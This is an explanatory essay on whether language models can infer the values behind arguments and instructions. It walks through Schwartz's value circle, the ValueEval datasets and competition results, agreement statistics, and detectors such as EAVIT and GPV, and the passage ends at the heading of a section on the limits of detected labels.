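# Can language models reliably infer the values behind human arguments and instructions?

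## What it means to read a value from a text

Value inference means trying to work out which broad goals guide people from what they write, say or choose. Psychologists usually ask people directly, with questionnaires. Since the early 2020s, computational linguists have instead trained or prompted language models to name the values in a piece of writing. These models are programs that learn the patterns of language from very large collections of text. Social scientists could use them to study values in more text than any team could read, and builders of AI systems could use them to make a system act on what its users care about. Whether either group can trust the results depends first on what the program is inferring, which is not obvious.

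### One argument and one instruction

*The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) presents 9,324 short arguments. Three crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) labelled each argument with values. In one argument, the writer opposes ending economic sanctions because "economic sanctions provide security and ensure that citizens are treated fairly." Its labels are societal security and a concern for equality and justice.

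Those labels give the *expressed value*, the value that readers find in a text whether or not its writer holds it. They may not match the *held value*, the one that matters to the writer. The argument comes from an older collection whose contributors were each asked to write one argument for and one against a given topic, so the person who defended sanctions also had to attack them. That person may care a great deal about security or hardly at all.

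Now suppose a legislator sends the same sentence to an AI system as a statement of her position and asks it to draft a reply on a new bill that would also keep medicines out of the sanctioned country. Security may be a reason to support the bill, and fairness to ordinary citizens a reason to oppose it. The sentence contains both values but does not rank them. Even if the system labels both values correctly, it must still infer a third thing, which is what the legislator would want in this new case.

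Instructions raise the same problem more sharply. Suppose a user tells the AI system that manages their calendar to decline all meetings on Fridays. A reader might find the value of independence in this instruction, or no value at all. The held value could be religious tradition, if Friday is a day of worship, or care for family, if the user spends Fridays with an ageing parent, or achievement, if the user is trying to finish a book. Then a school proposes a Friday meeting about the user's child. Taken literally, the instruction covers this meeting, but the user might not want the system to decline it. Even knowing the held value for certain would only narrow the possibilities, because a devout parent might go, suggest Monday, or want to be asked.

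In both examples the writer is also the *overseer*, the person or organisation whose instructions and aims the system serves. The writer and overseer can be different, as when an employee types instructions on a company's behalf. A system could then read the employee's values perfectly and still miss what the company wants.

### Values, preferences and attitudes

Shalom Schwartz, the psychologist behind the most widely used theory of values, defined them in 1994 as "transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles". Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) use the same definition. "Transsituational" means the goal stays the same from one situation to the next. For example, someone who values the natural environment does so both when shopping and when voting.

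A preference, by contrast, ranks the options in a particular choice, for example by putting the train above the plane for this trip. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable judgement of a particular object, such as disapproval of flying. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, distinguishes values from attitudes in this way, and also from personality traits. People may cite a trait to explain what they did ("I'm impatient"), but to justify it they usually cite their values, because they take values to be reasons. Since arguments are made up of reasons, they are a natural place to look for values.

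Inferring values from reasons is imprecise, though. Someone may disapprove of flying because they care about nature, fear for their safety or dislike displays of wealth. Schwartz (2022) holds that any attitude or action typically bears on more than one value, and that the trade-off among competing values guides what people do. He also holds that people are rarely conscious of this influence in everyday decisions. If so, a sincere writer might be unable to name the value that motivated them.

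Knowing that someone holds a value also leaves uncertainty about how they would apply it to a new case. Steinert reports the psychologist Gregory Maio's view that two people can both endorse loyalty, and even share the same abstract idea of it, but differ on what it requires in practice. The third target therefore needs its own test, because inferring what an overseer would want from a text requires going from the text to a value and then from the value to the new case, and the inference can fail at either step.

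### The Schwartz circle

Most work on value detection (automatically labelling a text with the values it expresses) takes its labels from Schwartz's list of values. His theory starts from three requirements of human life: people's biological needs, their need to coordinate with others, and the need of groups to survive and do well. Because everyone faces these requirements, he expects people in all cultures to recognise the values based on them.

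Earlier psychologists had also catalogued values, but Schwartz added a rule for how values relate to one another. Some goals are easy to pursue in the same action, while others conflict. In *Basic Human Values*, he gives the example that a person who seeks novelty is likely to undermine time-honoured customs, so stimulation conflicts with tradition. Tradition is compatible with conformity, since both call for submission to outside expectations. Placing compatible values side by side and conflicting values far apart produces a circle.

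The circle has four higher-order groups of values, which form two opposing pairs. Openness to change (independence and new experience) is opposite conservation (order, self-restraint and the preservation of the past), and self-enhancement (one's own success and dominance) is opposite self-transcendence (the welfare of others). The original 1992 theory divided the circle into 10 values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided it into 19.

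| Place on the circle | The 10 original values | The 19 refined values, with the goal of each |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Self-direction–thought (freedom to develop one's own ideas); self-direction–action (freedom to decide what one does); stimulation (excitement and novelty) |
| Between openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Hedonism (pleasure) |
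| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Achievement (success by social standards); power–dominance (control over people); power–resources (control over material and social resources) |
| Between self-enhancement and conservation | Formerly part of power | Face (a good public image, no humiliation) |
| Conservation | Security, tradition, conformity | Security–personal (safety in one's own surroundings); security–societal (safety and stability in society); tradition (keeping up cultural, family or religious customs); conformity–rules (obeying laws and formal duties); conformity–interpersonal (not upsetting others) |
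| Between conservation and self-transcendence | Formerly measured with tradition | Humility (a sense of one's own smallness in the larger scheme) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Benevolence–caring (devotion to people close to one); benevolence–dependability (being someone they can rely on); universalism–concern (equality and justice for all); universalism–nature (protecting the environment); universalism–tolerance (accepting people who are different) |

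Read downwards, the groups go once round the circle, so the last row borders on the first.

Schwartz and his colleagues expanded the list from 10 values to 19 to solve a measurement problem. Some of the original values were broad, so Schwartz had covered them with rather different questions. Answers to such questions correlate weakly with one another, and some of the questions also touched on the neighbouring value. Narrower values allow more uniform questions. Schwartz and his colleagues do not regard the 19 as natural units, however, because values shade into one another like colours on a colour wheel. Researchers can divide them into two groups or 19, depending on their purpose. The dataset with the sanctions argument uses its own division, with 20 categories and 54 finer values beneath them.

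For anyone who labels texts, the circle implies that some mistakes are worse than others. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, turn this into a formula. They number the 19 values in order and define the distance between value *i* and value *j* as

distance = (2/19) × the smaller of |*i* − *j*| and 19 − |*i* − *j*|.

Stimulation and hedonism are one step apart, so their distance is 2/19, or about 0.11. Stimulation and tradition are eight steps apart, which gives 16/19, or about 0.84, close to the maximum of 18/19. A program that mistakes stimulation for hedonism has made a small error, but if it mistakes stimulation for tradition, it has nearly reversed the text's meaning. The formula assumes equal steps for convenience, though Schwartz and Cieciuch point out that the theory fixes only the order of the values.

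Yeste and Rosso also define the usual detection task exactly. For each of 19 values, the program returns a one if a given sentence expresses the value and a zero if it doesn't. The annotators (the people who label the texts) had marked whether a sentence treats a value as attained or constrained, but Yeste and Rosso merge the two marks. A sentence that celebrates public order and one that laments its collapse therefore both get a one for security–societal. The output shows which values are present, but not their importance to the writer or their rank against each other, both of which are central to the psychological definition.

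### How a questionnaire measures the same values

Psychologists measure held values with a value inventory, a questionnaire that scores how much a person cares about each value on a fixed list. The current inventory for the 19 Schwartz values, the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR), has 57 items, three for each value. Each item describes an imaginary person in one sentence, and respondents rate how much that person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

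*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) reprints several items. "It is important to him to form his views independently" measures self-direction–thought, and "It is important to her to have a good time" measures hedonism. An item for conformity–interpersonal describes a person to whom it is important "never to annoy anyone". An item for security–societal, one of the two values in the sanctions argument, describes a person who wants "a strong state that can defend its citizens". For the other, universalism–concern, *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* quotes an item about a person who wants society to protect the weak and vulnerable. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives one for universalism–nature: "It is important to her to care for nature".

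None of these sentences uses the word "value". The reason, according to Schwartz (2021) in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, is that people who have never put their values into abstract words can still recognise them when they compare themselves with somebody else. The scale deliberately has four degrees of likeness and only two of unlikeness. Most people think it proper to care about values, so their answers cluster towards the upper end, where the scale needs finer steps.

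To score the questionnaire, the researcher averages the three answers for each value and then usually subtracts the respondent's average over all 57 items, because some people give high marks to everything. Suppose Ana answers the three items for societal security with 6, 5 and 6, an average of 5.67, and her average over the whole questionnaire is 5.2. Her centred score is +0.47. Ben answers 5, 4 and 5, an average of 4.67, but his overall average is only 3.7, so his centred score is +0.97. Societal security therefore ranks higher among Ben's priorities, even though Ana gave it higher marks. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* follows this convention and notes that some researchers criticise it. The choice of score matters for language models because a model that matches the raw scores may miss the priorities, and one that matches the priorities may miss the raw scores.

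### Reliability and validity

Researchers cannot measure a value directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the social science term *construct* for such a quantity and contrasts it with a person's height, which can be measured directly. Researchers see only indicators of a construct, such as ticks on a questionnaire or labels on a text, so they need a way to judge whether the indicators are any good.

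*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated or parallel measurements give the same result. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating human-AI systems, distinguishes stability over time, equivalence between versions of a test, and internal consistency among its parts. If a language model labels 100 arguments twice, a week apart, and gives 92 of them the same label both times, it is fairly stable. If slightly rewording the prompt changes 40 of the labels, equivalence is poor. For questionnaires, researchers usually report internal consistency as Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when the answers to the items for one value rise and fall together.

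*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures what it is named after. A program can be perfectly reliable without it. For example, a program that assigns societal security to every text containing the word "army" will produce the same labels every time, but it will mislabel a pacifist's essay against armies. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines language models as judges of other models' output, distinguishes random from systematic errors of measurement. Repeating the measurement reveals random errors, but a systematic error like this one comes back unchanged. The paper also treats validity as a matter of degree that depends on the context of use. A program might therefore measure the values expressed in debate speeches well but the values its users hold poorly.

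*Convergent validity* is agreement between two different measures of the same thing. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe the classic procedure for tests that have an outside criterion, in which researchers give people the test, obtain an independent measure of the same people, and compute the correlation. For held values, researchers would collect texts from people who also fill in the PVQ-RR, then compare the program's scores with the questionnaire scores. Independence matters because two language models that learned from much the same text may agree only because they share the same misreading, so their agreement is closer to a check of reliability.

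A test should agree with the right measure, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on tests of language models, adds that it should correlate *only* with tests of similar things. Psychologists call this discriminant validity. If a program's security scores correlate as closely with people's answers about wealth as with their answers about security, the program is probably measuring something more general than security. Comparisons between countries also require measurement invariance, meaning that a questionnaire works the same way in different groups.

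### The statistics of agreement

Studies of value detection mostly report the *F1 score*, which compares a program's labels with labels that people have given. Say that people found achievement in 12 texts. The program assigns achievement to 10 texts and is right about 6 of them. Its precision is 6/10, or 0.60, and its recall is 6/12, or 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.50 / (0.60 + 0.50) ≈ 0.55.

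Each of the 19 values has its own F1 score. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores, so a rare value like humility counts as much as a common one. Micro-F1 pools the labels for all values before computing a single score, so common values dominate it. Either way, a prediction counts as correct only if it matches the human label.

How far people agree among themselves is the business of *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects the agreement of two annotators for chance. Let two people judge whether each of 100 sentences expresses security. Both say yes to 10 and no to 80, and they split on the other 10, five each way. They agree on 90 per cent, which sounds excellent. But each of them said yes only 15 times, and two people who scattered 15 yeses at random would agree on about 74.5 per cent of the sentences (0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745). Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement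 that they actually filled:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*Krippendorff's alpha* serves the same purpose but starts from disagreement. In the example, the annotators disagree on 10 per cent of the sentences. Two labels drawn at random from the 200 they gave would differ about 25.6 per cent of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.256, again about 0.61. Researchers choose it when they have more than two annotators, when some labels are missing, or when the labels are grades on a scale. It is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha.

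For scores that put things in order there is *rank correlation*, which runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Suppose a questionnaire ranks a writer's values as security, benevolence, tradition, achievement, stimulation, and a program that has read the writer's essays ranks them as benevolence, security, tradition, stimulation, achievement. Four of the values are one place off. Spearman's formula takes the squared differences in rank, here 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4, and gives

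1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × (25 − 1)) = 0.80.

A program's ranking of a writer's values can correlate highly with the writer's questionnaire results even if the program has inferred nothing specific to that writer. If most people put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, a program could return the same typical ranking for everybody and still earn a high correlation person by person. A stricter test takes one value and ranks the people on it. If the questionnaire orders four writers 1, 2, 3, 4 on security and the program orders them 2, 1, 4, 3, the correlation is 0.60, which a program that gave everyone the same answer could not have produced. Interpreting a reported rank correlation therefore requires knowing whether the study ranked each person's values or ranked people on each value.

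### What the instruction leaves out

An AI system needs to make inferences of this kind because no instruction covers every case. The user who blocked out Fridays did not mention schools, and could not have listed every exception in advance. When such a case comes up, the system can apply the words literally, ask the user, or guess at the reasons behind the instruction. Asking about every gap would save the user little work, and always applying the words literally would often produce results nobody wanted. Some developers say in their guidelines for model behavior that models should consider the aims behind a request. Values are an attractive basis for the guess because, by definition, they apply across situations, unlike a preference about one Friday.

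The open question is which of the three targets researchers have tested, and against what standard. For expressed values, the natural standard is the judgement of other readers, so F1 and agreement among annotators are the right measures. For held values, the standard has to come from the writers themselves, through a value inventory or through what they do when they have to give something up. Predictions of what an overseer would want in a new case need to be checked against the overseer's own verdict on cases the system has not seen.

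## The case that models can detect values

In a debate about whaling, one side objects that whalers are wiping out species, and the other replies that whaling is part of many cultures. Readers can usually tell that the objection appeals to nature and the reply to tradition, though neither side names a value. *Adam-Smith at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Schroter, Dementieva and Groh, 2023) uses this debate to introduce a program that makes the same judgement automatically. The case for such programs is that if ordinary readers can recognise the values behind a text, they can label a few thousand texts, and a language model can learn from those labels to label millions more.

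Arguments often depend on a value that the writer leaves unstated. *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who defends social media by saying that "though it might make people less polite, it fosters free speech." To follow this argument, a reader must assume that free speech is good in general, and to agree with it, the reader must also rank free speech above politeness. On this view, a value detector supplies a premise that the argument needs, without having to guess at anyone's state of mind, and other readers can check whether it has supplied the right one.

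### From crowd labels to a decision

To build a detector, researchers need a list of values and texts that people have labelled with them. Johannes Kiesel and several co-authors produced both in 2022 with Webis-ArgValues-22, a dataset of 5,270 arguments, about 95 per cent of them from the United States. A year later, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues expanded the dataset to 9,324 arguments, including the defence of economic sanctions, adding material from a European Union consultation website, an Islamic religious text and *The New York Times*.

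Nineteen of the 20 categories in these datasets are Schwartz values. The other is universalism–objectivity, the search for truth through rational and unbiased thinking. Kiesel and his co-authors described the 54 more specific values by the kinds of argument that appeal to them. For instance, "have freedom of thought" covers arguments for less censorship.

Three crowdworkers then answered 54 yes-or-no questions about each argument, one for every finer value. They judged whether someone could justify the argument by that value, even if the crowdworkers themselves disagreed. The researchers told them to expect one to five justifications per argument, and to keep only the best-fitting ones if they had chosen more than ten. The 4,780 arguments that Mirzakhmedova and colleagues added required 774,360 answers.

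Where the workers disagreed, a statistical program, MACE, combined their answers, giving more weight to the workers who seemed more reliable. The researchers reread 727 arguments, including those where MACE's result was nearly tied, and corrected the labels where necessary. They then converted the 54 values into the 20 categories. Each argument now had a single set of labels, which later users of the dataset treat as correct.

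In the dataset, the defence of whaling has a premise (whaling is part of a great number of cultures), a conclusion (we should ban whaling) and a stance (against). Its labels are tradition and conformity–interpersonal, the value of not upsetting others. The program that Schroter and colleagues built joins the premise, conclusion and stance into one line of text and passes it to 12 language models. All 12 are descendants of BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers can fine-tune, or train further, for a particular task. Each model scores, from 0 to 1, its confidence that the argument appeals to each of 20 value categories. During training, an algorithm compared these scores with the crowd's labels for thousands of arguments and adjusted the models to bring the scores closer to the labels.

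The program averages the 12 results and assigns every category whose average is above 0.26. Suppose the averages are 0.72 for tradition, 0.31 for conformity–interpersonal, 0.14 for universalism–tolerance, and lower for every other category. The program then assigns tradition and conformity–interpersonal, as people did. With a threshold of 0.5, it would have missed conformity–interpersonal. Computer scientists call the program a multi-label classifier because it checks each category against the threshold separately and can assign several.

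Schroter and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.26 by testing every value from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, on 300 arguments kept out of the training data and picking the one with the highest F1 score. A low threshold suits this task because most categories are absent from most arguments, so the models are seldom very confident that one is present. But it also lets in more false labels. A researcher who wanted only the clearest appeals to tradition could raise the threshold, though the program would then miss more of the less clear ones. The same models can therefore assign different values to the same text, depending on which errors the user prefers.

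### ValueEval'23

Kiesel and colleagues used the enlarged dataset for an open competition, ValueEval'23, in which 39 teams submitted programs. The teams had 5,393 labelled arguments for training, and the main test used 1,576 others whose labels the organisers kept secret. Arguments with the same conclusion were kept in the same part of the data, so that no program would be tested on a conclusion from its training data. For the overall ranking, the organisers averaged precision and recall separately over the 20 categories and took the harmonic mean of the two averages, a slight variant of macro-F1.

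Schroter and colleagues' system won with a score of 0.56. An ordinary BERT model scored 0.42, and a program that assigned every category to every argument scored 0.26. The first two had evidently learned something about how people label values.

How much they had learned depended on the value. The best score for any single category was 0.87, for universalism–nature. Personal security reached 0.80, universalism–concern 0.78 and self-direction–action 0.71. For stimulation, hedonism, face and humility, no program got beyond 0.39. The gap is larger than it looks. The number of errors per correct label, counting both missed and false labels, is

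2 × (1 − F1) / F1.

An F1 of 0.87 therefore means about 0.3 errors for each correct label, and an F1 of 0.39 means about three.

The program that assigns every category provides a baseline for these scores. Its recall is always 1, and its precision equals the share of arguments that have the label, so it does well on common values regardless of what the arguments say. It scores 0.51 on personal security but only 0.17 on nature. The 0.87 for nature is therefore a much larger improvement over the baseline than the 0.80 for personal security, probably because people who argue about the environment use distinctive words. Even the poor score for hedonism is far above its baseline of 0.03.

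Programs had unusual difficulty with universalism–objectivity. Giving every argument this label scored 0.46, better than BERT's 0.33 and not far below the best program's 0.58. Schwartz and his colleagues had left truth-seeking out of their list because it correlated with values on all sides of the circle, and Kiesel and colleagues suspect that this is connected to the programs' difficulty. If they are right, that would suggest the other labels reflect some of the structure in Schwartz's theory.

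The organisers also tested the programs on unfamiliar kinds of writing. The best scores were 0.40 on 279 arguments from the Islamic text and 0.34 on 80 arguments from *The New York Times*, where assigning every value to every argument scored 0.13 and 0.15. Kiesel and colleagues call these results very encouraging, since the teams had no training data from either source. But the winning 12-model program scored only 0.25 on the newspaper arguments. Schroter and colleagues later found that one of its component models, used alone, scored 0.37 on those arguments and 0.55 on the main test. The other 11 models had therefore added almost nothing on the main test and lowered the score on the newspaper arguments.

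To show that models label "about as well" as people, we would need to compare the two, and none of these scores does that. The winning program's 0.56 would match human performance if a typical crowdworker also scored 0.56 against labels that other people had agreed on, but it would be far behind if the crowdworker scored 0.80. Beating single annotators on such a test would be much stronger evidence for this view than ranking first among programs.

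### Single sentences

The next competition, ValueEval'24, used longer texts and a more detailed task. Its organisers collected about 3,000 texts of 400 to 800 words in several languages (Touché, *Human Value Detection 2024*, 2024). People labelled each sentence with any of the 19 Schwartz values it referred to and marked whether each value was attained or constrained. Entrants could have their programs predict these marks as well as the values.

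The labelling guidelines draw fine distinctions. A sentence that mentions budgets or costs counts as power–resources only if money is an important part of the reasoning. Concern for a person's own health is personal security, but concern for the health of a social group is societal security. Protecting vulnerable people out of empathy is universalism–concern, while protecting them to avert a threat is societal security. A program has to make these distinctions from one sentence at a time, and about half the sentences in the English version express no value.

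The best program reached a macro-F1 of 0.39, compared with 0.24 for BERT and 0.06 for random guessing. The table gives its scores for some individual values, next to those from the year before.

| Value | 2023: best program for this value | 2023: assigning the value to every argument | 2024: winning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism–nature | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Security–personal | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
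| Universalism–concern | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Self-direction–action | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Hedonism | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Stimulation | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Face | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Humility | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The two competitions differ in their texts, labels and units, so the fall from 0.56 to 0.39 does not mean programs got worse. Nature was the easiest value to detect in both. Humility was one of the hardest in 2023 and the hardest for the 2024 winner, which never identified it correctly.

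Programs did much better at telling attained values from constrained ones. The best score was 0.83, and BERT scored 0.81. Touché scored this part only on values that people had already found in the sentence, so a program did not need to notice the value first. Noticing which value is at issue is the harder step. Once it is clear that the issue is public safety, for example, judging whether the sentence is good or bad news for public safety is apparently fairly easy.

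### Prompted models and hybrids

The winning programs in both years learned from thousands of labelled examples. With a larger language model, a researcher can instead write the definitions of the values into a prompt, add the text, and ask which values apply. *EAVIT* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on the ValueEval'23 test with GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. GPT-4o scored 0.52 with all 20 definitions in one prompt, 0.54 when asked about one value at a time, and 0.58 when it was also told to reason before answering.

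This is some of the best evidence that models can detect values. GPT-4o agreed with the crowd's labels about as well as the competition winner did, even though only the winner had been fine-tuned on them. A good general command of language and a definition must therefore be enough to detect much of what the crowdworkers noticed. But prompting has a weakness. When asked about one value at a time, the models answered yes more than 60 per cent of the time, which fell to 40 per cent when they reasoned first.

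Zhu and colleagues then combined the two approaches in a system called EAVIT. They fine-tuned a smaller model, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, to name the values in an argument and explain each choice. Because rare values had few examples, they used another model to write about 8,000 more arguments, many about those values. The fine-tuned model labels each new argument five times, with some randomness in its answers. EAVIT accepts values that come up all five times and rejects those that never come up. It sends the remaining values to GPT-4o, with definitions for those values only.

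In the whaling case, the smaller model might name tradition five times, conformity–interpersonal twice and universalism–tolerance once. EAVIT would accept tradition immediately and ask GPT-4o about the other two. On average, GPT-4o has to check only 3.3 of the 20 values, which cuts the text it processes from about 2,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 450.

EAVIT scored 0.69 on the ValueEval'23 test. Its smaller model alone scored 0.57, so each part corrects some of the other's mistakes. The gain over GPT-4o probably has two sources. The fine-tuned model may have learned to recognise values better, but it may also have learned these crowdworkers' habits, such as how many values they tended to tick. Both raise the score, but only better recognition would help with texts that other people labelled.

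Researchers have since used prompted models more widely for annotation, and Yeste and Rosso cite a 2026 study by Milkova and Rudnev as one example. As of late 2026, GPT-4o and Llama 2 are more than two years old and far behind the best models, so the scores above are a poor guide to how well prompting can work.

### From texts to people

A label such as tradition describes a text. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, set out to measure the writer. Their method, Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), turns a person's writing into something like a set of questionnaire items. A language model first breaks the text into short statements, which Ye and colleagues call perceptions. Each should express a value and make sense on its own. A second model, a version of Llama 3 that they trained for the purpose, decides whether a statement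 is relevant to a given value and estimates how likely it is to support or oppose that value. For a relevant statement that takes a side,

score = probability of support − probability of opposition.

If the model gives a 90 per cent chance of support and a 5 per cent chance of opposition, the score is 0.85. The writer's score for the value is the average over all such statements.

Ye and colleagues illustrate this with a child's diary. The child finds money and hands it to a police officer, chats with a friendly deskmate whose goal is to become a pilot, and hopes to do well in the next exam. GPV extracts the act of handing over the money and scores it for benevolence. It scores the hope of doing well for achievement and self-direction. An older tool, the Personal Values Dictionary, counts words that experts have linked to each value. It scores the child for power because the diary contains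 the word "money", and for self-direction because it contains "goal", although the goal is the deskmate's.

The trained model was tested on short statements about 50 values that were new to it. It judged relevance correctly 90.0 per cent of the time and the direction of support 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 79.8 and 87.5 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo. Both models' scores were much higher than the F1 scores in the competitions, but the task was easier. The statements came from a benchmark built on psychological questionnaires, whose items are written to express particular values and are less messy than blog posts.

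Ye and colleagues therefore also applied GPV to 791 blogs. About 87 per cent of the scores for single statements agreed with the blogger's overall score for the same value. When they plotted how the values correlated across bloggers, most values fell roughly where Schwartz's circle places them, but the conservation values lay apart from the rest. Women scored higher than men on benevolence, and men scored higher on power, as earlier questionnaire studies had found.

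This looks like good evidence of construct validity, but some of the structure may come from the model. Ye and colleagues suggest that GPV gives coherent results when applied to language models' output partly because their trained model has learned how values correlate. A model with that knowledge could arrange the bloggers' values in a circle even if the bloggers' own priorities didn't form one.

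Ye and colleagues compared GPV's scores with those of an independent measure, the Personal Values Dictionary, but the results give GPV only weak support. For the four higher-order groups of values, the correlations between matching groups were 0.04 for self-transcendence, 0.07 for conservation, 0.04 for openness to change and 0.09 for self-enhancement. Ye and colleagues accept that these are not strong but count them as support because they are positive, as theory predicts. With 791 blogs, however, correlations of up to about 0.07 in either direction could easily arise by chance. The dictionary makes crude mistakes, as the diary shows, so the disagreement may well be due to the dictionary rather than GPV. Even so, GPV still lacks a convincing independent check, and Ye and colleagues did not have the bloggers fill in a questionnaire.

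Another difficulty is that GPV averages only the statements relevant to a value, so a blogger who mentions helping a friend once can get the same benevolence score as one who writes about little else. The score measures how favourably a person writes about a value when it comes up, but not how much weight they give it relative to other values.

Zhu and colleagues tested EAVIT against questionnaire answers, but with simulated writers. They took 20 real people's answers to ten World Values Survey questions about Schwartz values, and had GPT-4 play each person and give opinions on 20 social topics. EAVIT recovered the questionnaire answers from these opinions with an average accuracy of 78 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-4o alone. This shows that a detector can recover values that a writer has deliberately put into a text, but real people do not write from a list of their values,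 and they often have reasons to hide or exaggerate them.

### Context, size and theory

Two studies from 2026 test ways to improve the labelling of single sentences. One obvious candidate is adding context, because a sentence about migration may appeal to societal security in one article and to compassion in another, and the reader may need the rest of the article to tell which. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, tested this on the English version of the ValueEval'24 data, changing one thing at a time. They fine-tuned two sizes of DeBERTa, a descendant of BERT, and prompted three much larger models without labelled examples.

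The trained models did better when given the whole document, or as much of it as fitted, instead of one sentence. The smaller DeBERTa's macro-F1 rose from 0.260 to 0.285, and the larger one's from 0.242 to 0.280. Adding only the two sentences on either side helped the smaller model but reduced the larger one's score to 0.207. The prompted models did worse with the whole document, some only slightly. Qwen2.5, with 72 billion parameters, fell from 0.215 to 0.171.

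Explanations of the values helped more reliably. Yeste and Rosso wrote 58 short notes that defined the values or explained how to tell similar ones apart, and a search program added the two most relevant notes to each input. This raised average scores by 0.013 to 0.030 for every model and every amount of context. The smaller DeBERTa achieved the study's best score, 0.314, when given both the document and the notes.

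They then replaced the relevant notes with two chosen at random. DeBERTa still scored 0.311, so almost all of its improvement had come from seeing the definitions repeatedly during training. They repeated the test on one prompted model, Gemma 3, and found that relevant notes helped but random ones made little or no difference. A model that isn't trained on the task apparently needs notes that are relevant to the sentence it is given.

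Even relevant notes could introduce errors as well as help correct them. When a minister argued that a country needed immigration to sustain its living standards, DeBERTa at first labelled the argument benevolence–caring. With the full document and two notes on societal security, it switched to the correct label, societal security. In the same article, a commissioner conceded that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. DeBERTa correctly labelled this conformity–rules without the notes, but wrongly added societal security with them.

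Size alone did not improve results. The larger DeBERTa was not reliably better than the smaller one, and the best prompted model scored 0.241, well below a trained model hundreds of times smaller. Yeste and Rosso warn against concluding from this that large models are bad at the task. They tested open models from 2024 and 2025, gave them no examples and had them answer with only a list of labels, and they describe the scores as a floor. GPT-4o matched a trained program on whole arguments, which also suggests that large models can do better. Labelling single sentences may depend more on a dataset's own conventions, such as when a mention of costs should be labelled as power, and a model can learn these more easily from examples than from a one-line definition.

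Schwartz's theory might also help, since it groups the values and specifies which conflict. One way to use it is a hierarchy, in which a program first decides whether a sentence expresses any value, or which of the four higher-order groups it belongs to, and then chooses the exact value. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso report from their earlier work that such designs can make results worse, because the second stage cannot recover what the first has discarded. If the first stage lets through 80 per cent of the sentences that express a value and the second finds the right value in 60 per cent of those, the program finds the right value in only 48 per cent overall.

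Their alternative uses the distances between values on the circle. They first tried to build these into training, with a penalty for confidence in values far from the correct one. Macro-F1 rose from 0.293 to 0.296, which was within the normal variation between training runs, and a circle with the values in random order did equally well. They then adjusted only the trained model's final choice of labels, making it easier to select neighbouring values together and harder to select opposing ones. They chose settings that would preserve macro-F1, which went from 0.293 to 0.294. The labels fit the circle slightly better, with a combined measure of misfit falling from 0.563 to 0.548. Neither a random order nor one based on which labels occur together in the data produced the same improvement.

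The adjustment changed the labels of only about 2.5 per cent of sentences. In one, the model correctly identified power–dominance but also added benevolence–dependability and universalism–concern, which are on the far side of the circle. The adjustment removed those two labels. Describing the circle in Qwen2.5's prompt also made its labels fit the theory better, but its F1 fell slightly, from 0.243 to 0.240.

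Yeste and Rosso were trying to isolate causes, and none of their programs approached the 2024 winner's score of 0.39. Still, adding text, parameters or theory each changed the score by only a few hundredths. Humility, self-direction–thought and conformity–interpersonal stayed below 0.18 in every version of the context study. Better models may yet solve this. The labels may also be part of the problem, because a program can't reliably predict labels that people assign inconsistently.

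### Readers and writers

A critic could accept all these results and still object that F1 measures agreement with annotators. The labels on the whaling argument would be just as correct if its writer cared nothing for tradition. The crowdworkers judged whether *someone* could use a given value to justify the argument, not whether the writer held that value. Even a perfect F1 of 1.00 would therefore show only that a detector can identify the values an argument expresses, not the values its writer holds.

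Defenders can reply that many uses need only expressed values. A political scientist who compares how newspapers present migration is studying what readers encounter, whatever the journalists privately believe. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues propose using detectors to choose arguments that will appeal to a particular audience, and to find values that both sides of a controversy share. An appeal to tradition can persuade a traditional audience even if its author is insincere. Developers of detectors often distinguish between the values a text expresses and the values its author holds. Yeste and Rosso intend their detector for studying large bodies of text and advise against using it to profile individuals. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, they add that a more coherent set of labels is not evidence that a person holds a value.

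This is a good reply, but it does not make every study of large collections reliable, because systematic errors do not cancel out over thousands of texts as random errors tend to. Imagine two newspapers that each appeal to societal security in 100 articles. The detector finds 70 of the appeals in the first, which writes about law and order, but only 45 in the second, which writes about protecting jobs from a recession. A researcher who trusted these counts would wrongly conclude that the first newspaper appeals to security over 50 per cent more often. The researcher can label a sample from each newspaper by hand and correct the counts. The F1 score from a competition cannot replace that check, since the winning program's score fell from 0.56 to 0.25 on newspaper arguments.

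The defence also does not cover an AI system that declines meetings on a user's behalf, because it needs to know what the user wants.

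## The case that detected labels do not reveal what people value

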